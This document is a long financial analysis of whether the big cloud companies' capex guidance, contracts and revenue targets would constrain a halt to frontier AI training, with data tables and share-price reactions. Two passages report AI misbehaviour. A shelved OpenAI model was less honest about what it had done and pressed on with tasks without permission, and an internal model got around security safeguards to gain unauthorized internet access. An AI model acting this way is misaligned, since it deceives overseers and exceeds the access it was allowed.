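It is harder to show that the analysts caused the change. They want their forecasts to be accurate, and some may have foreseen the change before the company announced it. Bae and colleagues found that the link was generally stronger for analysts with more expertise, and for companies whose investment tends to follow news about the industry and the economy. Both results fit the idea that managers learn from analysts, but the researchers concede that nobody can observe this learning directly. This may not matter much to whether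 guidance is a promise, because an analyst who forecasts $53 billion just after management has said $50 billion does not expect the company to keep to its number, whether or not she influences what it does.

The four cloud companies may differ from the average here. The analyst consensus for Microsoft's capex in the September 2026 quarter nearly matched the company's guidance, so by this measure analysts gave it almost no feedback. Microsoft still spent less than both figures.

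Analysts also use earnings calls to press companies to spend more or less. Bae and colleagues reproduce a 2013 question to United Rentals, an equipment-hire company, about "how committed you are to holding the line" on $1 billion of capex. The analyst seems to have taken the figure as a promise, but he also asked whether strong demand would raise it. Another analyst asked Corning, which makes glass for screens, whether it would consider cutting capex because sales had slowed. Schlumberger, an oil-services company, had to explain how it could reduce capex while its revenue was growing. After calls with at least one critical question about capex, companies made larger revisions to their guidance.

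Companies did not follow every call to spend less. Forecasts below a company's guidance were associated with lower spending when the company had plenty of cash and little debt, and so might be tempted to overinvest. Companies with little cash and heavy debt did not cut spending in response to such forecasts.

A separate study by Choi, Hann, Subasi and Zheng, described in Maryland Smith Research's *The Value of the CAPEX Forecast* (2020), examined how analysts' capex forecasts affect investment, whether or not management gives guidance. According to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2022), the forecasts do more to correct underinvestment when they signal good growth prospects, and more to correct overinvestment when they signal poor ones.

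### How closely companies keep to their forecasts

Companies often miss their capex forecasts by a wide margin. In Bae and colleagues' sample, the average gap between guided and actual capex, in either direction, was 7.1 percent of property, plant and equipment (PP&E) at the start of the year. For a company with $100 billion of PP&E and a $50 billion forecast, that gap would be $7.1 billion, or 14 percent of the forecast. Microsoft's October cut was smaller, at 3 percent of its forecast.

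Davidson, Du Pon and Ramasubramanian point out in *Don't Get to the Point. Overprecision in Management Capital Expenditure Forecasts* that spending more or less than forecast is not in itself good or bad news for investors. A company might underspend because it has dropped a project that no longer looks profitable, or overspend because it has found a better one. They also cite research showing that companies forecast capital spending less accurately than sales or earnings.

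The form of a forecast may indicate how readily a company will change it. In Davidson and colleagues' data, which run from 2003 to 2021, about half of companies gave a range. Among these, companies with narrower ranges forecast more accurately and revised more often. Companies that gave a single figure were less accurate and revised less often, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. But Amazon raised its single figure during 2026, just as Alphabet and Meta raised their ranges, so the average is a poor guide to any one company.

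Executives behave differently when they feel bound, as they do by dividends and earnings targets. In 2005 Alon Brav, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Roni Michaely reported that the 384 financial executives they surveyed were extremely reluctant to cut dividends. Many said they would first sell assets, lay off staff or pass up profitable projects. In the same year, Graham, Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal reported that most of the about 400 executives they surveyed would delay a new project to meet an earnings target, even if the delay cost the company some value.

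In both surveys, executives sacrifice investment to keep another figure steady. This supports the view that capex is comparatively easy to change. It also suggests that an executive considering a halt would worry less about the capex forecast than about the halt's effect on the following year's earnings.

### Companies that stop giving guidance

A company that stopped building might withdraw its forecast instead of lowering it, particularly if it did not know when it would start again. The closest evidence concerns earnings guidance. *Is Silence Golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2006) found 96 companies that publicly gave up quarterly earnings guidance between October 2000 and January 2006. Of these, 72 stopped giving guidance altogether and 24 switched to annual guidance.

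Their shares fell by an average of 4.8 percent over the three days around the announcement. The fall was larger for companies that later performed worse, so investors seem to have taken the decision as a sign of trouble, often correctly. Many of the companies had already had a poor year in the stock market. Analysts kept covering them, but made less accurate forecasts and disagreed more with one another, even though the companies put more information in their results.

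Few companies gave up guidance before Coca-Cola announced in December 2002 that it would. Announcements peaked soon afterwards, and at least 13 of the 96 companies said they were following others. The example of a respected company had made the decision easier to defend, much as Grenadier and colleagues' model would predict.

In Bae and colleagues' sample, 45 percent of the companies that gave capex guidance at least once later had a gap in it, compared with 28 percent for earnings guidance. Not giving guidance may still hurt companies. *Wait, What?*, a study of companies that do not disclose their capex plans, found less informed trading in their shares, especially when investors had expected guidance. Less informed trading was in turn associated with weaker performance and with investment that responded less to opportunities. The model in *Voluntary Disclosure, Price Informativeness, and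 Efficient Investment* (Lassak, 2024) shows that this loss can outweigh what companies gain from feedback when they do publish.

A company that alone stopped giving capex forecasts would also stand out. Brown (2005), in *Herd Behavior in Voluntary Disclosure Decisions*, found that companies tend to follow one another in deciding whether to issue them. Competition for investors' attention is another reason to publish. According to *Management Forecasts in Crowded Sectors*, companies issue more guidance, especially on capex, when their shares move closely with the rest of their sector. If one cloud company withdrew its forecast while the other three kept theirs, investors might assume that its customers had disappeared. A much lower forecast with a stated reason would make that suspicion less likely.

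### From a revision to a halt

All this research covers ordinary changes by ordinary companies. If the company with $100 billion of PP&E stopped building on July 1, it would spend $25 billion instead of $50 billion. The gap would be 25 percent of PP&E, about three and a half times the average in Bae and colleagues' sample. A halt for the whole year would double the gap. The researchers also replaced the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end with less extreme ones to limit the influence of outliers. That is standard practice, but it makes their results least informative about changes as large as a halt. Even Meta's cut in 2023 left most of its planned spending in place.

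Feedback from analysts might also push a company to end a halt early. Suppose the company lowered its forecast from $50 billion to $30 billion, and analysts who expected it to resume soon forecast $35 billion. If the usual relationship held, the company would spend about $2.9 billion more than it otherwise would. That could be because the analysts guessed the restart date correctly. But if managers do learn from such forecasts, they would be learning from people who knew about customers and suppliers, and probably very little about why the model was dangerous.

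Jayaraman and Wu find that well-informed managers adjust less to the market. An executive who has seen alarming test results knows something investors don't, so their reaction gives her little reason to change her mind. She can revise her forecast, as companies routinely do, but she cannot expect investors to tell her that she should.

Departing from a spending plan also appears to be costly even when investors have never seen the plan. *Capital Budgeting, Uncertainty, and Misallocation* (Charoenwong, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) used confidential surveys by Japan's Ministry of Finance, which cover about 6,000 listed and unlisted companies a year. Early in each financial year, companies reported how much they planned to invest. Their expected productivity alone explained 8 percent of the variation in what they actually invested, and adding their plans raised this to 47 percent.

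Companies invested more than planned after good news and less after bad. But for each 1 percent of a company's capital by which investment departed from the plan, the next year's profit margin was about 0.3 percentage points lower. The average margin was 6.7 percent. Because the researchers compared companies with similar productivity and investment, bad luck is less likely to explain both the departure and the lower margin, but it remains possible. They suggest that changing a plan creates problems with financing and coordination.

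Contracts can make a plan even harder to change. When Davidson and colleagues asked companies how they prepare their forecasts, one replied that most of its capital spending, such as its spending on aircraft, came from contracts it had generally signed well before finalizing the year's plan. That company would struggle to stop spending at short notice even if it had never published a forecast.

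## The case that contracts and revenue targets bind more than guidance

A company can withdraw a spending forecast on a single earnings call, but its contracts with suppliers, landlords and customers would still bind it. Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to remarks from its October call that Fitzgerald quotes. It also had $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Together these are more than five times the $195 billion to $205 billion that Alphabet expected to spend on capex in 2026. If such obligations hold a company to its plans, guidance is only the part of its commitment that investors see most easily, and withdrawing it would change little.

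### What Alphabet has agreed to pay for

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the advertising news site PPC Land, gives more detailed figures from Alphabet's filing for the quarter. The table compares them with the figures Alphabet (2026) filed three months earlier.

| Alphabet's obligations, in billions of dollars | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
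| Purchase commitments | 811.0 | 924.4 |
| Leases not yet begun | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Backstops and guarantees (most it could have to pay) | 51.4 | 98.5 |

Most of the purchase commitments are for servers, data centers and components, which Alphabet buys through long-term supply agreements and ordinary purchase orders. The rest are for energy and content licenses. Some of the components are inventory, which Alphabet intends to sell. In the second quarter of 2026, it began to record revenue from selling systems built around its own AI chips (TPUs). Energy, content and inventory don't count as capex, so the $924 billion overstates the future capex Alphabet has already agreed to.

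Even so, the contracts cover a large amount of spending over the next few years. Of the $811 billion in June, about $201 billion was due within a year. Alphabet expected to complete most of its supply agreements and content licenses by the end of 2030. If it paid the remaining $610 billion evenly from July 2027 through the end of 2030, the payments would be about $174 billion a year, roughly the annual rate at which its operations produced cash in the first half of 2026. The true annual figure is somewhat lower because some energy contracts run as late as 2054.

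Alphabet's purchase commitments grew by $113 billion between June and September, more than twice what it spent on capex in those three months, but its capex guidance for 2026 did not change. An investor who followed only the guidance would have missed the decision to commit that money.

### Leases and shared projects at Microsoft and Meta

At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier (Microsoft, 2025). The 2026 figure comes from the news site btw.media, which drew on the company's annual filing. Most of the leases are for data centers. They start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and last one to 20 years. Some still depend on conditions in the contracts, so Microsoft may never owe the full amount.

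The sum is less alarming when spread over time. If the average lease lasted 15 years, the rent would come to about $22 billion a year once every lease had started, or about 14 percent of Microsoft's operating income in fiscal 2026. Many of these leases will stay out of capex now that Microsoft assumes a longer life for its buildings, which makes them a good example of an obligation that capex guidance hardly covers.

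Meta has a different arrangement for two large projects in Louisiana and Texas. Fitzgerald reports that it owns 20 percent of them and has committed to invest the same share of their expected $41 billion cost, or about $8 billion. Meta will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. Fitzgerald did not know whether Meta's share of the construction cost would appear in its capex. Either way, if Meta stopped building everything it controls, it would still have partners who had put up most of the money expecting Meta to rent the sites.

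These figures should not be added to Alphabet's. A 20-year lease that starts in 2033 puts much less pressure on a company than an order for chips due next spring, though both count at full value in the totals.

### How much of 2026 a halt could still change

The four companies had spent over $515 billion by September 30, which left at most $205 billion to $225 billion of their combined 2026 forecast. The next table shows how far 2026 capex would fall if all four stopped spending completely on a given day, assuming they would otherwise have spread the remainder evenly over the last three months.

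| Date of a complete halt | Fall in 2026 capex, in billions of dollars | Share of the year's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1 | 205–225 | 28–30% |
| November 1 | 137–150 | 19–20% |
| December 1 | 68–75 | about 10% |

Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, 64 to 68 percent of its forecast. On the same assumption, a halt on December 1 would cut its 2026 total by $21 billion to $24 billion, or 9 or 10 percent of the property, plant and equipment it owned in January. That miss would be only a little larger than the average in Bae and colleagues' sample, which was 7.1 percent on the same measure. Meta had more of its forecast left to spend, having used 59 to 64 percent.

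In practice the fall would be even smaller, because Alphabet counts capex when it pays. At the end of June it owed $16.2 billion for property and equipment it had already bought. If it owed a similar amount in December, paying those bills could make up much of that month's capex even after Alphabet had placed its last order.

Late in the year, then, a halt hardly disturbs the current forecast. The larger costs would come from contracts for later years.

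### Which obligations a company could escape

On the July 2026 call, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. She answered that most of the company's capex now goes to processors, which have fairly short lead times, so if demand changed "you just slow down" those purchases. Microsoft put processors' share of capex at roughly two-thirds for the June quarter. Hood called spending on land and data centers "actually quite flexible" because Microsoft can change the timing of construction or install chips in stages.

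If Hood is right, contracts bind Microsoft much less than the totals suggest. But she had a reason to sound flexible, since Moerdler was asking on behalf of investors worried about a glut. She also gave no figure for the chips Microsoft had already ordered, and she was discussing what would happen if demand fell. If customers still wanted the capacity, Microsoft could stop buying chips just as easily, but it would be turning away sales.

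Alphabet's position looks nearly the opposite. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending in the September quarter, and its supply agreements reserve production capacity for this kind of equipment years in advance. A company that designs its own chips may have to reserve factory capacity and memory earlier than one that buys more finished chips from Nvidia or AMD. That would explain some of the difference, though Microsoft designs chips too.

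To get out of a supply agreement, Alphabet would have to pay the guaranteed amount, take the goods and find a use for them, or persuade the supplier to deliver later. While chips are scarce, suppliers might readily agree to a delay, because they could sell the same output to someone else. Alphabet could also sell more TPU systems to other companies instead of installing them itself.

Energy contracts are harder to exit. Alphabet's last from two to 26 years and generally include take-or-pay terms, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses any. Alphabet describes the termination fees as "substantive". Its totals exclude contracts without a fixed minimum, which are presumably cheaper to abandon.

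Leases vary in how firmly they bind a company. Alphabet's leases that have not yet begun have non-cancelable terms of one to 26 years, while Microsoft (2025) noted that some of its existing leases gave it an option to terminate within a year. A tenant that cannot cancel can often sublet, and then loses only the difference between the rent it pays and the rent it receives.

The backstops in Alphabet's table are promises to cover other companies' bills, mainly for data centers, if those companies default. Alphabet would then have the right to take over the lease and use or sublet the building. In some circumstances it can end a backstop early by paying a fee. A halt at Alphabet alone would probably not trigger any of these promises, since the tenants would carry on as before.

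Stopping construction already under way would cost Alphabet money even if every supplier agreed to lenient terms. In June it had $122.8 billion of assets that were not yet in service, over a third of the value of all its property and equipment. A half-finished data center earns nothing until it is finished. If the company decided to abandon such projects for good, US rules might also require it to disclose the expected cost to investors.

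Most of these exits depend on finding someone else to take the capacity. A company that halted alone in late 2026 would have had little trouble doing so, because demand for computing power exceeded supply. If all four companies halted together, they would all be trying to sublet buildings and resell chips, and the usual buyers would have stopped buying. Alphabet has warned investors that in the event of "industry challenges" it could have excess capacity that it "cannot easily redeploy". Some of the tenants it backstops might also fail.

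A joint halt would remove the fear of losing ground to rivals, but it would make the contracts more expensive to escape than if one company halted alone. A company that halts alone may defeat its own purpose if it sublets a data center to another AI developer, which can use the chips to train the kind of model the company had stopped training.

Alphabet could afford much of this, since it held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. But in the following quarter its capex came to 121 percent of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Across the four companies, trailing twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. A halt would reduce the need to raise money, but the companies would still owe interest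 on their existing debt. Alphabet told buyers of its June share issue that the proceeds were for general corporate purposes, including AI infrastructure, so it can spend them on something else.

### Revenue that depends on new data centers

On its October 2026 call, Amazon told investors it believed that AWS "can grow north of 40% in each of 2027 and in 2028". It added that AWS could become a business with a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Two years of 40 percent growth would nearly double AWS's revenue. Amazon plans to spend most of its $220 billion capex on AWS.

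This forecast is far more precise than Amazon's plan to spend "meaningfully more" on capex in 2027. If the company stopped building in December 2026, analysts would ask about the 40 percent figure before they asked about the capex plan.

Suppose a halt cut AWS's growth in 2027 to 20 percent. If growth then returned to 40 percent, revenue in 2028 would be 14 percent below the level Amazon had led investors to expect. To reach that level, AWS would have to grow by 63 percent in 2028 and add a very large amount of capacity in a short time. A halt of a few months might do less damage, particularly if customers waited.

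The AWS figure is only a forecast, and Amazon hedged it by saying what AWS "can" do. In law it may be no firmer than capex guidance, but it probably constrains executives more. The executives surveyed by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal were willing to delay projects to meet an earnings target, and AWS's growth feeds directly into Amazon's earnings. Investors have also had to accept heavy spending in return for that growth. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Halting construction would improve cash flow quickly, but it would take away the growth that was supposed to justify the outflow.

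Microsoft's revenue depends more on signed contracts. At the end of June 2026, its business customers had agreed to pay it $678 billion for products and services it had yet to deliver. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* (2026) gives $368 billion for a year earlier, and most of the increase came in one quarter, when the total rose from $392 billion to $625 billion. If Microsoft failed to deliver, it would let down particular customers who hold contracts, which is more serious than disappointing analysts.

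A halt would threaten the later part of the $678 billion more than the part due soon. Microsoft expected to deliver about 30 percent, or roughly $203 billion, within twelve months. Its cloud business had just brought in $214 billion in a year, so its existing data centers could probably handle much of the work due in that time, although they also serve customers who have no long-term contract. The other $475 billion or so had more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft has been adding data centers partly to serve it.

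OpenAI accounts for at least $218 billion of Microsoft's contracted revenue, or about a third. Excluding OpenAI, contracted revenue grew 25 percent over the year. The total a year earlier was $368 billion, so contracts with other customers can have come to no more than about $460 billion. OpenAI trains frontier models itself. If Microsoft stopped building and OpenAI had halted training for the same reason, OpenAI might be happy to take its capacity later. Otherwise, it would have the most to complain about of any customer.

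Rijo reports that Alphabet has a similar backlog of $567.7 billion. Of this, $16.8 billion is due from Crux AI, a venture that Google partly owns. Alphabet has warned investors that its large, long-term agreements could increase its liabilities if it, its suppliers or its customers fail to meet their obligations.

Some financial targets do not discourage a halt. In July Microsoft also said it expected positive free cash flow in fiscal 2027. Stopping construction would make that easier to achieve, at least until the lost revenue outweighed the savings.

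### What guidance still adds

Contracts limit how fast a company can cut spending, but they don't require it to spend more than it has agreed to. If Alphabet's payments are spread evenly, as before, its June purchase commitments come to about $188 billion for calendar 2027. Even if all of that were capex, it would be less than the capex Alphabet expected for 2026, and the company expects a significant increase in 2027.

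Suppose Alphabet plans to spend $280 billion in 2027, a figure invented for illustration. On that estimate, at least $92 billion would lie outside the June contracts. In January, before publishing a forecast, Alphabet could drop that $92 billion without breaking a contract or contradicting its guidance. After announcing $280 billion in February, it could still drop the spending without breaking a contract, but everyone would see the cut. Guidance matters here because it makes the decision public while the company can still change it.

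The amount of spending not yet committed may be shrinking, however. Alphabet added $113 billion of purchase commitments in one quarter, before it had given any figure for 2027. If it kept signing at that rate, its February forecast would largely describe purchases it had already agreed to make, and withdrawing the forecast would save it very little. Microsoft says it can leave its most expensive decisions until later. If so, its executives have more freedom to stop than Alphabet's, and a public forecast is more likely to influence what they do.

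## The case that guidance commits companies to computing capacity, not to larger models

Alphabet's supply agreements oblige it to pay for servers, but Alphabet decides what to run on them. Capex guidance also leaves that decision to the company. In October 2026 Amazon told investors that most of its $220 billion in capital spending was for AWS, and Alphabet said that the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went into technical infrastructure to support its investments in AI. Neither company tied the money to larger models, and Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence, recorded none on either call. A company could therefore stop training more capable models, use the machines to serve paying customers, and still buy and build everything it had forecast.

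For this to work, the machines have to suit customers, and there have to be enough customers to fill them.

### Whether customers could use the machines

Companies train models and run finished ones on largely the same kinds of chips. A big training run also needs very fast connections among thousands of chips. A company that used such a cluster only to answer customers' questions would have overpaid for its network, but it would still earn money from the chips.

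On the July 2026 call, Keirstead asked how Microsoft would benefit if customers moved to open or custom models. Hood replied that Azure could run whichever model they chose, and that he should think of the infrastructure as "pretty fungible". She meant that the same machines can run different models, which is not quite the same as saying that machines used by researchers can be switched to serving customers.

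Microsoft's sales are better evidence. During the quarter, its engineers got more work out of existing chips and brought new ones into service sooner, and Hood said that Azure "quickly monetized" the extra capacity. She called the imbalance between demand and supply "relatively extreme". If Microsoft's researchers had given up some of their chips to Azure, that capacity would probably have sold just as fast. The transfer would also have raised short-run profit by adding revenue and cutting research computing, which Microsoft counts as an operating expense.

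Microsoft also does not yet depend heavily on the companies that train the most capable models. Nearly 90 percent of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for fiscal 2026 came from other customers. Frontier model companies supplied the remaining $21 billion or slightly more, which would be about a fifth of Azure's revenue if they spent all of it there. They use some of the capacity they buy to serve their own users, so a training halt would put only part of that revenue at risk. Microsoft's future revenue is more exposed, since OpenAI accounts for about a third of the work that customers have contracted for. But all the growth in contracted work between March and June came from customers other than the frontier companies.

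### How much computing goes into training

Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. By its estimate, only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

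Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. The estimate relies on press reports of the company's own late-2025 projections and assumes that what Anthropic called training costs covers all its research computing. The split may have changed since. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. At that rate of growth, research could use far more chips even if its share of computing fell.

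Final training runs can be small. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

By a rough estimate, Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 is more than a thousand times the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. If one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for 90 days, and costs about $140 million.

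The biggest models may need much more. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a claim about "most" models does not rule out the largest ones exceeding 10^26, and guessed that Anthropic's next big run might take 1.5 × 10^27. That run would cost about $2.1 billion at the same price, still little more than 1 percent of Microsoft's forecast.

So a company could cancel its final training runs without much trouble for its spending plans, but that might not stop models from improving. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the low figures, and developers find better algorithms largely through experiments. Kaplan also showed that a model can improve a great deal after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Three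 successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. If a halt covered only pretraining, developers could still improve models through algorithmic experiments and reinforcement learning.

### How many more customers a halt would require

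A halt meant to stop progress would have to cover most research computing as well. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI in roughly this way, by moving chips from capabilities research to other uses, chiefly serving customers. In its illustration, which uses invented percentages, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a developer's computing, and the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The developer would have to find nearly 2.7 times as much customer use for its machines.

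The next table applies the same reasoning to the estimates above. It assumes that every developer divides its computing as Anthropic did in 2025 and uses a tenth of its research computing for final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024. The middle row also uses Epoch AI's estimate that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

| What stops | Share of computing freed | Extra customer use needed to fill it |
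| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training runs at one developer | 6% | 15% |
| All research at the leading developers | Under 30% of the world's total | Under 43% |
| All research at one developer | 60% | 150% |

The last two rows overstate the problem somewhat, because safety research would continue during a halt. Even so, they show why the view is much easier to defend for a cloud company than for a developer. A developer that stopped its research would have to find customers for more than half its machines, while a cloud company with many other customers would have to do so for a far smaller share.

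The extra use would also have to last as long as the halt. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity, with 30 used for research and 70 serving customers, and both its capacity and customer demand grow 40 percent a year. A year into a halt it has 140 units, but customers would ordinarily want only 98. Unmet demand could fill some of the difference, and lower prices could fill more. If that weren't enough, the company would have more machines than it could use, and its next capex forecast would probably be lower.

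### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Some proposals would barely affect the use of machines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping or pausing AI development but wants to slow it, as he had urged in September. He proposes a legal waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

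The rule would restrict one use of one model. The developer could still sell the model to customers, and its researchers could keep using the previous one. For that reason, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the wait would cause little delay. Using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

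Capex plans run for much longer than ninety days, which is about 4 percent of the six years that Alphabet expects its servers to last. Delays of this length already happen in ordinary business, such as the late deliveries behind Microsoft's October cut. Amodei's wait would require less change, since no delivery would have to arrive late.

On a smaller scale, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The six-week delay is very small next to the company's spending plans. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes that figure from the company's IPO filing.

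But a delay that is easy to fit into a spending plan may also do little for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He expects more from the waiting periods, and estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He favors pausing AI research altogether, which would free far more machines.

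### What happened when OpenAI shelved a model

OpenAI halted a model release on September 28, 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with a task without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

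The four companies updated their capex guidance about a month later. Amazon and Alphabet kept their figures, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Only Microsoft, which has a lot of contracted business with OpenAI, lowered its forecast, and Hood attributed the cut to the late deliveries. There is no sign that the shelved model changed any company's spending plan.

The capacity view predicts this, but it is a weak test. OpenAI had already used the computing needed to train GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could keep using its older models, and the company intended to build more capable ones. Suppliers therefore had no reason to expect fewer orders. OpenAI is also not one of the four companies, so a change in its plans would be harder to see.

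A second decision that month came closer to a training halt. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The October guidance came after that delay too. Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, so the four companies' first chance to reflect it in guidance will be early 2027, if they keep to their usual timetable.

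### Whether demand would last without better models

Customers may be buying computing now partly because they expect better models later. If progress stopped, some might drop projects that today's models can't quite manage. Anthropic's filing supports this worry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that the business will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. He puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, well above Forlini's figure. A developer that stopped improving its models while its rivals continued might struggle to pay such bills, and its cloud suppliers would then lose revenue.

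Remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, on the July call suggest that much of the demand would survive a halt. He said that every model is substitutable and that a small Microsoft model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. Customers who want cheap, adequate models don't need more advanced ones. If one developer halted alone, customers who wanted something newer could choose another developer's model from the more than 11,000 on Azure, so Microsoft would keep much of the revenue even though the developer lost the sale.

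Models that are cheaper to run create a different difficulty, because they need fewer chips. Microsoft reported that one of its models had cut GPU costs in its Dynamics 365 business software by 89 percent. After that saving, use would have to grow about ninefold to fill the same machines. This isn't a problem during a shortage, because Azure sells whatever capacity its engineers free up. But during a long training halt, engineers would keep making models cheaper to run, and researchers would no longer use the spare chips for training.

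Demand is a harder problem for Meta, which has much less outside cloud business than the other three. But in October 2026 Meta told investors that Muse, its AI agent, was "very compute-intensive to run", so the company could move many machines from training to Muse and still meet its guidance.

However, Muse was not yet profitable. Meta expected it to become so through revenue growth and a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency over the next year. Until then, giving Muse more chips would help Meta meet its spending forecast but might not earn a return on them. After that improvement, Muse would need ten times as much use to occupy the same chips. Meta could rent out the surplus, but the tenants might be rivals still training new models. SpaceX, for example, now rents out some of its data centers to tenants that include Anthropic and Google.

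### How a training halt would look to investors

For the first few quarters, investors could probably distinguish a training halt from falling demand. After a halt, capex would stay on plan, and cloud revenue would rise as customers started using the machines that researchers had used. A company losing customers would be more likely to have idle capacity and cut its orders.

The difference would fade as the halt went on. Once the company had caught up with demand, its growth would slow and it might cut prices to fill its machines, much as it would if customers were leaving. If it then lowered its capex forecast, it would have to persuade investors that its decision to stop training had caused the surplus. Some would suspect it of using safety as an excuse, as in Grenadier and colleagues' model.

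Dean and Larsen's proposal might help with this, although they designed it to verify a slowdown, not to inform investors. Each developer would publish how it had divided its computing, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. They believe thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Investors could then see if research shrank while customer use grew. Dean and Larsen eventually want the figures included in financial disclosures, so that a company would face real penalties for misreporting. They accept that executives might still lie or mislabel capabilities research.

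### The companies and halts the view fits best

The view is strongest for Microsoft and for halts that last from a few weeks to about a year. Microsoft is short of capacity, has many kinds of customers and runs other developers' models on its platform. Azure's revenue was growing 43 percent a year in the June quarter. If research used 30 percent of Microsoft's machines (an invented figure), about one extra year of growth at that rate would fill them. Amazon is in a similar position as long as it can sell capacity as fast as it installs it. Alphabet also has a large cloud business, but it has committed further ahead than Microsoft appears to have, so it would have less room to correct a mistake about demand.

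For Meta, the view is convincing only for a halt of weeks or a few months, because a longer halt would leave the company relying on an unprofitable product to use the chips. If any of the four companies halted for several years, it would eventually face the question of why it was still building data centers planned partly for research. It could meet this year's guidance in full and still have to give a much lower figure for a later year.

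## How share prices have reacted to spending plans and to talk of a slowdown

If investors treat spending guidance as a promise, a company's shares should fall within hours of a cut to its forecast. That has seldom happened to the four companies since 2022. Their shares have fallen more often after increases in the forecast, and have risen soon after most cuts. But the companies announced nearly all of these changes alongside quarterly results, and investors seem to have cared more about growth than about capex.

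### Announcements from 2022 to 2026

The table lists some of the best-known cases. Price changes are for the next trading day, except those marked "after hours", which are for the evening the results came out. Guidance is in billions of dollars.

| Results published | Company | Capex guidance | Share price | Other news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 26, 2022 | Meta | 34–39 for 2023, after 32–33 for 2022 | −24.6% | Profit halved; larger losses ahead on virtual reality |
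| February 1, 2023 | Meta | 2023 cut from 34–37 to 30–33 | +23.3% | $40 billion for share buybacks; revenue above forecasts |
| April 24, 2024 | Meta | 2024 raised from 30–37 to 35–40 | −10.6% | Weak revenue forecast |
| October 29, 2025 | Meta | 2025 raised from 66–72 to 70–72; bigger increase in 2026 | −11.3% | $15.9 billion tax charge |
| January 28, 2026 | Meta | 115–135 for 2026; consensus about 110 | +10.4% | Revenue forecast far above expectations |
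| January 28, 2026 | Microsoft | Lower capex in the next quarter | −10% | Capex just reported was above forecasts; Azure growth looked soft |
| February 4, 2026 | Alphabet | 175–185 for 2026; consensus about 116 | About +1%, after hours | Sales and profit above forecasts |
| February 5, 2026 | Amazon | 200 for 2026; consensus about 147 | −5.6% | Profit forecast below expectations |
| April 29, 2026 | Meta | 2026 raised from 115–135 to 125–145 | Over −6%, after hours | Revenue up 33% |
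| October 28, 2026 | Alphabet | 195–205 for 2026, unchanged | −12.6% | Growth below forecasts; negative free cash flow |
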